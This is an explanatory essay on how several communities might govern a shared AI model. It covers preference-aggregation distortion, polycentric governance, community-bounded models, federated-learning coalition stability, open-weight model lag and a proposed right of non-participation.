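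In practice, scores cannot be adjusted freely, because one program has to score every possible answer. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that such a program can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The proof assumes complete comparisons and a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features. It shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

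A correct count of comparisons still leaves out how much each person cares. Suppose everyone in A and B, along with the five members of C who voted yes, gains or loses one unit of satisfaction depending on whether the vote about the songs goes their way. The yes side then has 605 units at stake, and the opponents in A and B have 300. If each of C's 95 opponents would lose more than about 3.2 units, reciting the songs does more harm than good, even though a majority of 605 people voted for it.

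Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much satisfaction such missing information can cost. They define distortion, in the worst case, as:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

Utility here is a person's satisfaction with an answer, from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and at 2 people get half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers answer x to answer y with this probability:

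P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β, which is the same for everyone, sets how reliably people pick the answer they like better. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference picks the option they prefer 99.3 per cent of the time. The limit is then about 2.5, which means that in the worst case even the best method achieves only about 40 per cent of the possible satisfaction. Higher values of β lower that share, because a person who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much better it is.

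The standard method can do roughly twice as badly when β is large. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the original, and under that constraint the worst case grows exponentially with β. Depending on how the developer selects the pairs, it can even be unlimited for a fixed β. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in direct comparisons. It reaches the theoretical limit with or without the constraint. These results assume a single question, unlimited comparisons and a model that can learn any mixture of answers. They describe the worst possible population, and a real one may fare much better.

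Asking people how strongly they feel would supply the missing information, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, the rater pulls the average down from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't change it, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly the rater objects. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons can reveal far more than asking for one, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

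In the newest result, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that gives different groups different answers. They prove that its distortion stays within the same worst-case limit for every named group at once, even when the groups overlap. The result still relies on the assumption about how people choose, and the operator must name the groups in advance and know each user's groups both in training and in use. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. When nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, distortion approaches 1.

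The guarantee needs much more data than C can provide. With four possible answers, three groups and one comparison from each of the 1,000 members, the formula gives an upper limit of about 6 on the margin by which another answer could beat the model's among C's members. That margin can never exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out. C would need to supply more than 2,000 comparisons to bring the limit below 1, though the method might work well in practice with fewer.

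More data would not protect the songs either. The method is designed to satisfy each group with the answers its own members receive, so it does not account for C's objection to what A hears.

### Many centres of decision

In polycentric governance, many formally independent decision-making centres operate under some common rules. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where reformers saw only a chaos of overlapping agencies. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades testing it.

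*Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's (2009) prize lecture, describes studies of policing that found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. However, radio communication and crime laboratories worked more efficiently when a metropolitan area had only a few providers. Barraclough's layered plan for New Zealand similarly combines local rules of behaviour with shared computing.

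In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems delivered more water to the far end of the system, produced more crops and stayed in better repair than government-run ones. Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions. Most of the people affected could help change the rules, and the monitors answered to the users. Penalties started small, disputes were easy to settle, the government recognised local rules, and larger systems had several layers of organisation. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported these principles.

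For A, B and C, a polycentric arrangement might look like this:

| Matter | Who decides | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The community the material comes from | Nobody trains on another community's restricted material |
| Weights | Each community for its own module or adapter, all three for the base model | Everyone can test a new base model before it goes into use |
| Local rules | Each community, for answers to its own members | Local rules must respect the shared floor |
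| Shared floor | All three, with a majority in each to change it | Protections for communities and individuals apply from the start |
| Disputes | A panel with one member from each community and an outside chair | Disputed cultural material stays out until the panel decides, but health information stays available |

The evidence from irrigation applies best to computing time because, as with water, what one community uses is unavailable to another. A community that takes too much can be warned and then lose part of its share. Hearing a secret song doesn't use it up, but the community it belongs to cannot make listeners forget it, so small initial penalties would come too late. The arrangement therefore has to prevent disclosure.

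Ostrom's lecture also gives a reason to negotiate the floor instead of letting the operator impose it. In experiments in Colombian villages, some participants could discuss how much wood to take from an imaginary forest, while others faced an official limit with a small chance of inspection. Those under the official limit took more, though the experiments do not show what strict enforcement would have achieved.

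### Bounded community models and a federation of libraries

Audrey Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, want communities to have small models of their own, which they call Kami, after the spirits of particular places in Shinto. A Kami serves one defined community and has no authority beyond it. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, explains that a Kami runs under deliberate limits on its computing power and reach, and shuts down on a set date unless its community renews it.

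Stanger's example is a county historical society with a Kami trained on land records, the local newspaper and oral histories. A resident at the library asks about her grandmother's farm and gets an answer that cites the box and folder. If she finds a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The Kami's charter lasts three years, while the archive is permanent.

*Inside the Kami*, from Tang and Green's Civic AI project, adds that each Kami should be a specialist that its community can replace. It concedes that specialisation does not solve governance, since someone can still misuse a specialist. *Civic AI*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, presents the approach as an addition to existing alignment methods. C's members-only model with its public stories could be a Kami. That would remove many disagreements with A about tone and teaching, but a separate model run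 by A could still recite C's songs if someone had recorded them.

Stanger, a political scientist, wants to connect such models in a federation that civil society would found and govern. She proposes four principles. Users would have to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, operators could prove what their machines run without reading users' conversations, local institutions would be in charge, and people could take their accumulated data elsewhere. The first could be part of a minimum set of rules for all communities, since no community should be able to get help making a pathogen by voting for it.

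She would prefer to start with libraries. The United States has about 9,000 public library systems with 17,000 outlets, which are locally governed but share catalogues and lend to one another. Each could host a model under its own board. She estimates that a founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions, which need not all be libraries, would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and that the full system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

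The founding figure is about $10 million per institution, about 18 times the initial budget of Latam-GPT. Stanger compares the full cost with the industry's spending on infrastructure and finds it would be about 2 per cent a year, but that shows only that the country could afford the system. The estimate is her own, and she offers the derivation on request instead of publishing it with the article. Without a breakdown into machines, staff and training, a library board cannot tell whether $10 million is too much or too little.

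She also says Taiwan already runs these practices at the scale of a state. Taiwan's record supports her claim for public deliberation and open correction of information, but it does not show that hundreds of institutions can maintain their own models, which is the expensive part of her plan.

### Delay, capture, control and harms that spread

Dividing decisions among several bodies slows them down. If a user in A discovers a phrasing that makes the model recite a song, C cannot wait for three councils to meet. The arrangement could let C suspend answers about its own material at once, with the panel deciding later whether to restore them. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) similarly reserves vetoes for high-risk uses and relies on consultation for low-risk ones. Some delay is useful, though. Stanger notes that in Taiwan's assembly, support for requiring platforms to disclose their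 algorithms fell by 27.5 points once participants had considered the drawbacks.

Local control can also give power to local leaders. One family may dominate C's council and describe its own preferences as tradition, and a small body with few outside observers can be easier to capture than a large one. Scheduled renewal votes by all members, published decisions and appeals to someone outside the community all help, but they depend on knowing who legitimately speaks for C, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit they have no clear method for that. Central control does not avoid the problem, because whoever captures the centre controls every community's model. A floor of protections for individuals limits the damage in both cases, but it does not settle what to do about members who dissent from the group.

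Control of the machines is harder to divide. An operator that owns the servers can ignore the panel. Moving the model to a local computer may not help either. Stanger warns that when a program runs on the user's own machine under permissions the vendor can revise, the vendor is still in charge. Technical proof of what a server is running would expose unauthorised changes, and she cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a working example. It would not stop the operator from shutting the system down. To keep the model running after a shutdown, the communities need their own copies of the weights and a second host that has already tested them. Three communities with 1,000 members between them may be able to afford this for a small model, but probably not for a large one.

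Finally, some harms cross the boundaries on which the arrangement relies. In a workshop described in *Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026), 15 participants imagined a world in which every shared resource has an AI steward. They foresaw stewards of overlapping groups bargaining over the same person, and Hu argues that no steward should be inescapable. The three-hour workshop produced speculation rather than evidence, but communities do overlap. A child with one parent in B and another in C belongs to both, and the two communities' local rules may require different answers.

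A floor whose rules depend on the subject of a question, not on who asks it, handles some of these cases. The model would withhold C's songs from everyone, including the child. Where the floor has no rule, the user could choose which community's answer to read, or the panel could decide. Neither option helps people outside all three communities, who have no vote. If A, B and C all allowed their model to write fraudulent messages to strangers, only a wider authority such as the state could protect the victims.

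## When a community gains by joining, and when by staying out

Communities A, B and C need common rules only if they share a model, and any of them might do better alone. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) worked out when participants gain by joining a simple form of federated learning. Each participant trains on its own data, as it would in Project Tapestry, and a coordinator averages the results. Donahue and Kleinberg treat joining as voluntary and assume that each participant wants the smallest expected error on its own data.

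### Random error and the pull of the others

Suppose several communities each want to know how many days their own members mourn on average, and each asks a few of them. With so few answers, a community's estimate may be far off by chance, and adding the other communities' answers reduces that risk. But if people in the other communities mourn for longer, their answers also bias the estimate upward.

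Which effect wins depends on two quantities. The first, μ, is how much individual answers vary within a community. The second, σ², is how much the true averages vary from one community to another. A community j that has n_j answers and works alone has an expected squared error of:

μ / n_j

If it joins a pool of N answers and everyone uses the pooled average, its expected error is:

μ/N + σ² × [Σ n_i² + (N − n_j)²] / N², with the sum taken over every community i except j

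The first term is the random error, which shrinks as the pool grows. The second is the pull of the others. It has two parts because the other communities may each differ from the typical community, and so may j itself. With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, four pairs of communities come out like this:

| Answers held | Error alone | Error in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2 each | 1.5 each | Both gain |
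| 20 and 20 | 0.5 each | 0.75 each | Both lose |
| 5 and 50 | 2 and 0.2 | 1.835 and 0.198 | Both gain slightly |
| 10 and 50 | 1 and 0.2 | 1.556 and 0.222 | Both lose |

When a community with 10 answers joins one with 50, its random error falls from 1 to 10/60, or 0.167. But the other community's influence adds (50² + 50²)/60², or 1.389, to its error. Its estimate becomes steadier but mostly reflects the other community.

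Both members of each pair gain or lose together. This is true of any two communities, because the formulas reduce to the same condition for both. Joining helps when:

2 n_1 n_2 / (n_1 + n_2) < μ/σ²

The left side is the harmonic mean of the two counts, which stays close to the smaller one. It is 9.1 for counts of 5 and 50, and 16.7 for counts of 10 and 50. Since μ/σ² is 10, a community with 5 answers gains from any single partner, however large, and the partner gains a little too.

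### Which groups hold together

Among three or more communities, interests can diverge. Donahue and Kleinberg use two tests of whether a grouping will last. A grouping is core-stable if no set of communities could all lower their error by leaving to form their own group. It is individually stable if no single community would rather work alone or move to another group that would accept it.

A single group containing everyone is core-stable when every community has fewer than μ/σ² answers, which is 10 in these examples, and when every community has more, they all do best alone. If the communities differed twice as much, so that σ² was 2, the threshold would fall to 5. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when communities come in two sizes, small and large, an individually stable grouping always exists, though the one they construct may not be core-stable.

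A stable grouping may not be the best one. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, give an example with 1, 8 and 15 answers, which here belong to C, B and A:

| Grouping | C's error | B's error | A's error | Average, weighted by answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 1.25 |
| A with B, C alone | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 1.268 |
| A with C, B alone | 2.4 | 1.25 | 0.633 | 0.911 |
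| B with C, A alone | 2.7 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 0.907 |
| All together | 1.8 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 0.913 |

C would like everyone in one group, but A and B each do slightly better alone than in a group of three. Pairing B with C gives the lowest average error. But C leaves B for A because it does better there, and A accepts C because A's error also falls. B then works alone, and its error rises from 1.136 to 1.25. Only the pairing of A with C is individually stable.

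In this example, the average error is less than half a per cent above the lowest possible. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the total error of an individually stable grouping is at most nine times the lowest possible. They also show how to find the best grouping. Every community starts alone, and communities then join a single group, from the smallest upwards, until the next one would do worse by joining. The largest communities therefore stay out. Similarly, if one member of a group would rather work alone, so would every larger member.

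### Sharing with local adaptation

Communities can also share without all using the same average. Each one can mix the shared estimate with its own:

adapted estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × shared estimate

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if a community chooses the best w, joining always has a lower expected error than working alone. Their formula gives these results for the same four pairs:

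| Answers held | Error alone | Error with local adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2 each | 1.333 each |
| 20 and 20 | 0.5 each | 0.417 each |
| 5 and 50 | 2 and 0.2 | 1.048 and 0.190 |
| 10 and 50 | 1 and 0.2 | 0.688 and 0.188 |

Now every pair gains. In the last one, the best w is 0.625 for both communities. The one with 10 answers relies mainly on its own estimate and takes a little from its neighbour, which cuts its error by almost a third. A shared base model with a separate adapter for each community works in a loosely similar way, so communities that differ considerably may still gain from a common base.

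A smaller group can still be more attractive than the full one. Donahue and Kleinberg give the example of three communities with 30 answers each and a fourth with 300. The three small communities have an error of 0.280 if all four join, but 0.278 if they leave the large one out. This reason for splitting disappears if each community can weight every other community separately, since it can give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero. Every community then does best in the full group, and the error of the small ones falls to 0.269. The coordinator has to keep the contributions separate to allow this, as FlexOlmo does with its removable expert modules.

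### What the formulas leave out

The results are averages over many possible communities, and an unusual community can do much worse. If two communities with 5 answers each really differ by two days of mourning, pooling leaves both with an error of 2, the same as working alone. If they differ by four days, pooling raises each one's error to 5. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that participants don't know how far they are from the others, but C probably has some idea and should use it when deciding whether to join.

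A language model is also far more complex than an average because it learns thousands of things at once, and communities differ more on some of them than on others. The difference between communities, σ², would be near zero for arithmetic and large for mourning, so the same shared training could improve a model's help with homework and make its answers about funerals worse. Donahue and Kleinberg call their models "deliberately stylized". Their numbers are useful for understanding why size and difference matter, but no community could use them to calculate whether to join a real project.

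An error score also leaves out control and dignity. C may not want outsiders' text to shape what a model says about its dead, however accurate the result. One could count this as a drawback of belonging. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, does this for drawbacks such as computing, delay and loss of privacy, which a coordinator offsets with payments. In tests on five versions of an image-recognition task, dividing the surplus equally left no stable grouping in three. Payments based on how much each pair of participants gained from working together led to the grouping with the highest estimated value in all five.

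Payments are a sensible way to cover electricity and staff time. They work less well for C's objection, because C may not accept the loss at any price. When the gain from joining is small, even a mild objection can be reason enough to stay out. The community with 50 answers lowers its error by only 0.0017 when it pools with the one that has 5, so it has almost no reason to accept rules it dislikes.

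### The commercial alternative

A community that stays out can use a commercial model instead of working alone. Suppose such a model had an error of 1.2 on the question about mourning. Two communities with 5 answers each could reach an error of 1.333 by pooling and adapting, which is much better than 2 but still worse than the commercial model. Staying independent of the commercial model would therefore increase their error by 0.133.

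For real language models, researchers usually express this disadvantage as a delay: how long ago the best commercial model reached the level of today's best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. A commercial model had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading commercial model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay grows between open-weight releases, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out.

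Other measures suggest that open models lag further behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months for early 2026 on its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private testers may have used hosting firms that run open models badly. The gap could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind, because of tighter American chip controls and because companies are making it harder to train on their models' answers.

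A delay of three to seven months is a fairly small sacrifice for control. Most communities would face a longer delay, however, because they cannot run the best open models. The research firm RedMonk considers Kimi K3, an earlier version, too large to run locally, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights and would need about 4,800 gigabytes of memory, while the version with 27 billion weights needs 54. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics processors catch up with the frontier within a year, so a community with one good machine should expect a delay closer to a year.

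Adapting a model adds delay. Latam-GPT came out in February 2026, but its base model, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024. By Raschka's measure, even the largest version of Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release. By the time Latam-GPT launched, its base was therefore at least 21 months behind, not counting whatever capability the regional training added.

How much this matters depends on what a community uses the model for. None of these indexes measures whether a model explains death in B's way or finds the right recording in an archive. RedMonk argues that what matters is whether a model is good enough, and thinks open models became good enough between April and July 2026, judged against the leading commercial models of November 2025. A community that wants help with translation and local records probably loses little by using an open model. It may lose more if its members rely on the model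 for medical questions or to protect their computers.

C could also use both, with a commercial model for homework and its own for public stories. But it would pay to maintain a model its members seldom open, as happened with the chatbots CIP's groups designed. Its independence would also depend on companies continuing to publish weights. According to @IT, Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. Any weights C had already downloaded would fall further behind newer models each month.

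### When a large contributor leaves

Donahue and Kleinberg let any participant leave, even if this harms the others. When the community with 50 answers leaves the one with 5, its own error rises from 0.198 to 0.2, while the small community's rises from 1.835 to 2, an increase 100 times as large. With local adaptation, the partnership is more valuable, so ending it does more harm. The small community's error nearly doubles, from 1.048 to 2, while the large one's rises by 5 per cent.

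This gives A bargaining power over C, since A can threaten to leave and would lose almost nothing by doing so. C can make a comparable threat only if its material is rare.

Experiments suggest that the damage from a departure depends on how much the departing participant's data overlap with the data that remain. *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions* (2021) simulated removing single manufacturers from a group of ten. Accuracy changed little, except for a few manufacturers with very little data. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) warns that departures can remove crucial information and leave the remaining participants with more work. According to *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025), participants with similar data can make up for a missing one, which can then still use the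 shared model with little loss. If A and B speak the same language, the model would probably still handle that language well after A left. If only A had supplied medical texts, B and C would lose most of the model's medical knowledge, while A would still have its texts.

When a community leaves, costs can also rise for those who stay. Suppose the shared machines cost 10,000 dollars a year, split equally among 1,000 members, so each pays 10 dollars. If community A's 600 members leave and the total cost stays the same, the other 400 have to pay 25 dollars each.

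The communities could require everyone's consent before a member leaves. Hasan treats this condition as separate from, and stronger than, a group's right to refuse newcomers, and does not analyse it. It would protect B and C from a sudden departure by A, but it would also let A force C to stay. A notice period would be fairer, with the departing community paying its share of the running costs until the period ends. The length could depend on the community's size, so that A had to give a year's notice while C could leave at once.

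## What a right of non-participation would cover

A notice period governs how a community leaves a model it once agreed to join, but many people never agreed to join. Suppose a woman in C wants nothing to do with the shared model. Her voice is on an old recording that could end up in the training data. A visitor once wrote an article about her family's funerals, so the model may describe them. Her employer expects her to draft letters with the model, the clinic uses it to decide which patients see a doctor first, and C's members vote on the model's rules every spring.

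Someone who wants to stay out completely has to refuse five things: giving data, being represented or recognised by the model, using it, being subject to decisions made with it, and helping to govern it. Nobody they could ask has the power to grant all five refusals.

### Five things to refuse

| What she refuses | Who holds the right | Who owes the duty | What honouring it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
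| Giving data | The person who spoke or wrote the material; the community, for what it holds in common | Anyone who collects the material, trains on it or passes it on | Asking first, and keeping a record of what went in |
| Being represented or recognised | The person or community that the model would describe, imitate or identify | The developer and every operator | Blocking certain outputs, whoever asks for them |
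| Using the model | Each person | Employers, schools and public offices | Another way to do the same task, without a penalty |
| Being subject to its decisions | The person whose case it is; the whole community, if one decision affects everyone | The body that makes the decision | Someone who decides without the model, or a choice not to use it at all |
| Governing it | Each member and each community | Whoever runs the votes and meetings | Rules that also protect people who stay away |

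People can refuse some of these and accept others. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes BizChat, an AI tool for business planning that researchers offered to entrepreneurs through a small business centre. A screen asked users whether the researchers could collect their interactions, with names removed, for a study. Those who declined could still use the whole tool and could change their minds at any time. Eighteen of the 48 users opted out.

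A community can allow some uses of its data and not others. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) mentions SILO, a design that keeps sensitive text out of training and lets the model retrieve it only when answering. The owner can then remove the text without retraining the model. C could supply its public stories this way.

Withholding data does not stop a model from representing the woman in C, because the model can still learn about her family's funerals from the visitor's article.

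Some decisions also cannot be made separately for each person. Rashid Mushkani, an urban planning researcher in Montréal, studies models that score streets from photographs and could help a city decide where to spend money. A resident who objects to the scores still lives on the street. Mushkani (2026) points out in *The urban right to AI* that residents often cannot opt out of public services that use AI. An individual can challenge such a decision, but only the city or the whole neighbourhood can refuse the system. In the clinic, by contrast, a nurse could assess one patient without the model. Proposals such as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* suit cases of that kind.

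People may refuse to govern because it takes time, even if their refusal looks like apathy. *Participation in the age of foundation models* warns that people who are already marginalised may not want to donate that time, especially when the work includes collecting and managing large datasets. Organisers then have to decide how to treat missing votes, and their choice can change the result. Mushkani's research shows a related problem. Residents compared images of public spaces from an ordinary image generator with images from a version trained on local people's preferences. They preferred the trained version in 700 comparisons and the ordinary one in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100. The trained version therefore won 70 per cent of the comparisons in which people expressed a preference, but only a third of the total.

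Mushkani kept the neutral answers as a result in their own right, but acknowledged that they might reflect tiredness or unclear images as well as indecision. Someone who stays at home has given even less information than someone who answers neutrally. If the woman in C skips the spring vote, the organisers should not count her as agreeing with whoever wins.

### Liberty, claim, power and immunity

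In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld observed that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations between people. Each gives something to one side and a matching position to the other:

| Relation | What the woman in C has | What the other side has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | No duty to take part | No claim that she take part | She may decline to record a song |
| Claim | An entitlement to how others treat her | A duty to treat her that way | The operator must not train on her voice |
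| Power | The ability to change someone's duties by her own act | A liability to have its duties changed | She withdraws her permission, and the operator must remove the recording |
| Immunity | Protection from having her position changed | No power to change it | A and B cannot cancel her refusal by a vote |

A bare liberty to abstain does little to protect the woman's data. She may decline to make new recordings, but the operator may be equally free to train on the old one. To stop that, she needs a claim that others not include her. A liberty seems closer to what she wants when it comes to using the model, since nobody else can type her letters into it for her. But if her employer is free to dismiss her for declining, she will probably use it anyway, so she also needs a claim against being penalised.

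A power to withdraw matters because people who consent, such as speakers recorded for a language programme, often cannot foresee later uses. If a speaker withdrew permission, the operator would have a duty to remove the recording, but it may be unable to remove what a model has already learned from it.

An immunity prevents the other side from changing the terms. Without one, an operator could promise never to train on private conversations and then change its policy the following year. The founding agreement between A, B and C would give C an immunity by allowing changes to the shared floor only with a majority in each community. The woman would need a similar protection against C itself to stop her neighbours from overriding her refusal by vote.

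The five refusals call for different combinations of claims, liberties, powers and immunities. For data, a person needs a claim, a power to withdraw and an immunity. For governing, a liberty to stay away may be enough if she also has an immunity against losing her basic protections by not voting.

### Who has to act

Opt-in and opt-out both let people choose whether to take part, but someone who does nothing is left out under opt-in and included under opt-out. Under opt-in, the operator has a duty to leave a person out, and that person has the power to release the operator from that duty. Under opt-out, the operator is free to include a person unless that person uses their power to impose the duty.

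Suppose 40 of C's members want their voices in the model, 40 do not, and 20 have no view. Only half of the people on each side fill in a form. Opt-in includes 20 people and leaves out 20 who wanted to be included. Opt-out includes 80, of whom 20 wanted to stay out and 20 had no view. Each arrangement gets the wishes of 20 people wrong, but the mistakes under opt-in are easier to correct. The operator can add a missing voice later, but it may never be able to fully remove one that the model has already learned from. This is a good reason to prefer opt-in for training data, though it has less force for a feature that users can switch off at any time.

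People also need to know they have been included before they can opt out. Researchers who study unconscious smartphone use, for example, may not be able to explain what an algorithm will infer about participants. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* calls informed consent elusive in such cases and describes meaningful opt-out as "virtually non-existent" in unregulated consumer apps.

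BizChat avoided much of this problem by asking people when they arrived. More than a third declined, which suggests that many people will refuse when refusing is easy and they lose nothing by it. However, the group was small, and the study did not compare asking on arrival with a setting that users had to find for themselves.

### The phrase in law

No law or charter appears to use the phrase "right of non-participation". Existing law instead protects particular refusals. For example, data protection and copyright rules cover some refusals to give data. One of the closest general rights is the freedom not to join an association. The legal guide *Right not to associate* explains that international law recognises that nobody may force a person to belong to one. This could protect the woman from having to join a cooperative that owned the model, but it would not stop the cooperative from training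 on her voice.

For groups, the American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the Organization of American States adopted in 2016, comes closer. It recognises the right of peoples living in voluntary isolation to remain in that condition. This is a much fuller withdrawal than C wants, since C shares schools and clinics with its neighbours.

Some writers have proposed broader rights. Bhorat (2023) argues in a discussion paper for a general right to be free from automated systems and AI. An opinion piece in The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, proposes "AI-free sanctuaries", where people could refuse AI support without sanctions, in sensitive areas of life that they choose and for as long as they choose. The opposite right, to take part, has more explicit wording. The *Jakarta Declaration on the Right to Participate* (2025) sets out a right for people with experience of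 forced displacement or statelessness to take part in decisions that affect them, although it is an independent declaration and not a treaty.

### The argument for the right

Since the law does not supply a general right, its supporters need a moral argument. The main one has three premises:

1. People and communities have authority over certain matters, such as who may hear their songs.
2. Including them in a model without their consent overrides that authority.
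3. No public interest is strong enough to justify overriding it.

If all three are true, nobody may include people without their consent in matters over which they have authority.

**Text by outsiders.** C made the songs, but the visitor wrote the article. If the first premise gave C authority over everything anyone wrote about it, C could silence a former member who described being beaten by an elder. The premise is plausible only for a narrower set of things, such as the songs and a person's own voice. C's authority would then cover a verse the visitor copied down without permission, but not her description of the afternoon.

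C can still reasonably complain if the model presents the visitor's account as C's own. The operator can address this by having the model attribute the account to the visitor. C then keeps its authority over who speaks in its name without gaining control over what others say about it.

A language is harder to assign to an owner than a song is. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that languages may lack agreed boundaries or even agreed names, and that some Indigenous communities regard their language as belonging to the land. If B and C speak closely related dialects, C cannot keep its dialect out of the model without also restricting what B's speakers may contribute.

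Smart and colleagues nevertheless defend a right of refusal and say developers should respect communities that do not want their language digitised. A developer can do this without accepting that C owns the language, by agreeing not to collect data from C's members while leaving B's members free to contribute what they like.

**Knowledge already public.** Suppose a radio station broadcast one of C's songs forty years ago, perhaps without asking C. Including the song in a model could still override C's authority, even though the song is no longer secret. The broadcast reached only the people listening that evening, while the model could recite the song to anyone at any time and compose new ones in the same style. If earlier publication always ended a community's authority, one careless broadcaster could permanently end C's authority over its songs.

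Contextual integrity, an idea Mushkani uses in his research, helps explain the difference. Under this idea, the acceptable uses of information depend on the setting in which people shared it. A family that let a local station play a song after a death did not thereby agree to imitations of the song. The second premise is much weaker for ordinary facts. If all the neighbours know that C buries its dead within three days, a model that repeats this does not override anyone's authority.

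**Free-riding.** An objection to the third premise is that people who refuse may still benefit from what others give. If the woman withheld her data but used the model every day, A's members might feel she was taking advantage of them. The African Charter makes the freedom not to join an association subject to an obligation of solidarity, so even a right to stay out can come with duties to others.

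The objection does not apply to someone who also refuses to use the model, because she takes nothing from it. For someone who uses the model but withholds her data, the strength of the objection depends on the resources she uses, mainly computing time. She could pay for that time with money instead of contributing data, just as people who do not volunteer at a village festival may still buy a ticket. The danger is that everyone does the same, leaving too little data to build the model. BizChat does not show how serious this danger is, because its users were withholding data from a study and the tool worked without it.

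Refusal can also make the model worse for people who depend on it. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people stop using a speech system that misunderstands them. Its developers then receive fewer corrections and less representative recordings, so the system serves the same groups even worse and more people give up. The account is theoretical, and the paper does not measure the size of the effect.

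The effect should be strongest in small communities. In the earlier example of estimating how long people mourn, a community working alone with 5 answers had an expected error of 2. If two of the five people refuse, the error rises to 3.33. If two people refuse in a community with 50 answers, it rises only from 0.2 to 0.208. The formula assumes that those who refuse resemble those who stay. If C's most traditional members are the ones who refuse, the remaining answers will misrepresent C, and collecting more answers from willing people will not correct that.

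A patient in C might get worse medical advice because her neighbours withheld their records. But most countries do not force people to give blood, even though patients need it, and they usually need a transfusion more urgently than a better model. Many countries do require doctors to report certain infectious diseases, because an unreported case can endanger others directly. The third premise is false if it means that no public interest could be strong enough to override a refusal. A weaker version is more defensible, in which a refusal could be overridden only to prevent a serious and specific danger to others, not to improve a model.

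Developers could also do more before blaming people who leave. Cunningham and colleagues regard mistrust as a rational response to risk, particularly in communities that states or companies have monitored. An operator that stored less audio and fixed the errors people reported might persuade some of those who left to return.

With these limits, the argument is strongest for C's restricted songs and the woman's own voice. It does not give C a veto over journalism, criticism or common knowledge. It also does little to support a right to refuse to use the model or vote on its rules, but the woman can refuse both on the simpler ground that nobody has shown why she should have to do either.

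### The Right to AI

In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "Right to AI", which looks like the opposite of a right not to take part. It would entitle every person and community affected by AI to help shape, criticise and govern it. They take the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents have a right to shape their city and should not leave it to planners and markets. They argue that AI has become similar infrastructure and that its training data come from social life, so the public should own and manage those data collectively.

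"The Right to AI" distinguishes a privilege right, which lets people use a technology, from a power right, which lets them change it, and intends the right it proposes to be a power right. It also ranks arrangements in four tiers: in the first, consumers have almost no influence; in the second, private companies are in charge but take some advice; in the third, governments are in charge; and in the fourth, citizens are. Someone who wants no AI at all has no obvious place on this scale, because every tier includes an AI system.

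The Right to AI in Mushkani's thesis allows more scope for refusal. It includes the authority to "contest, revise, and decommission such systems" and lets communities withdraw their authorisation. C's members could therefore exercise the right by voting to switch the model off.

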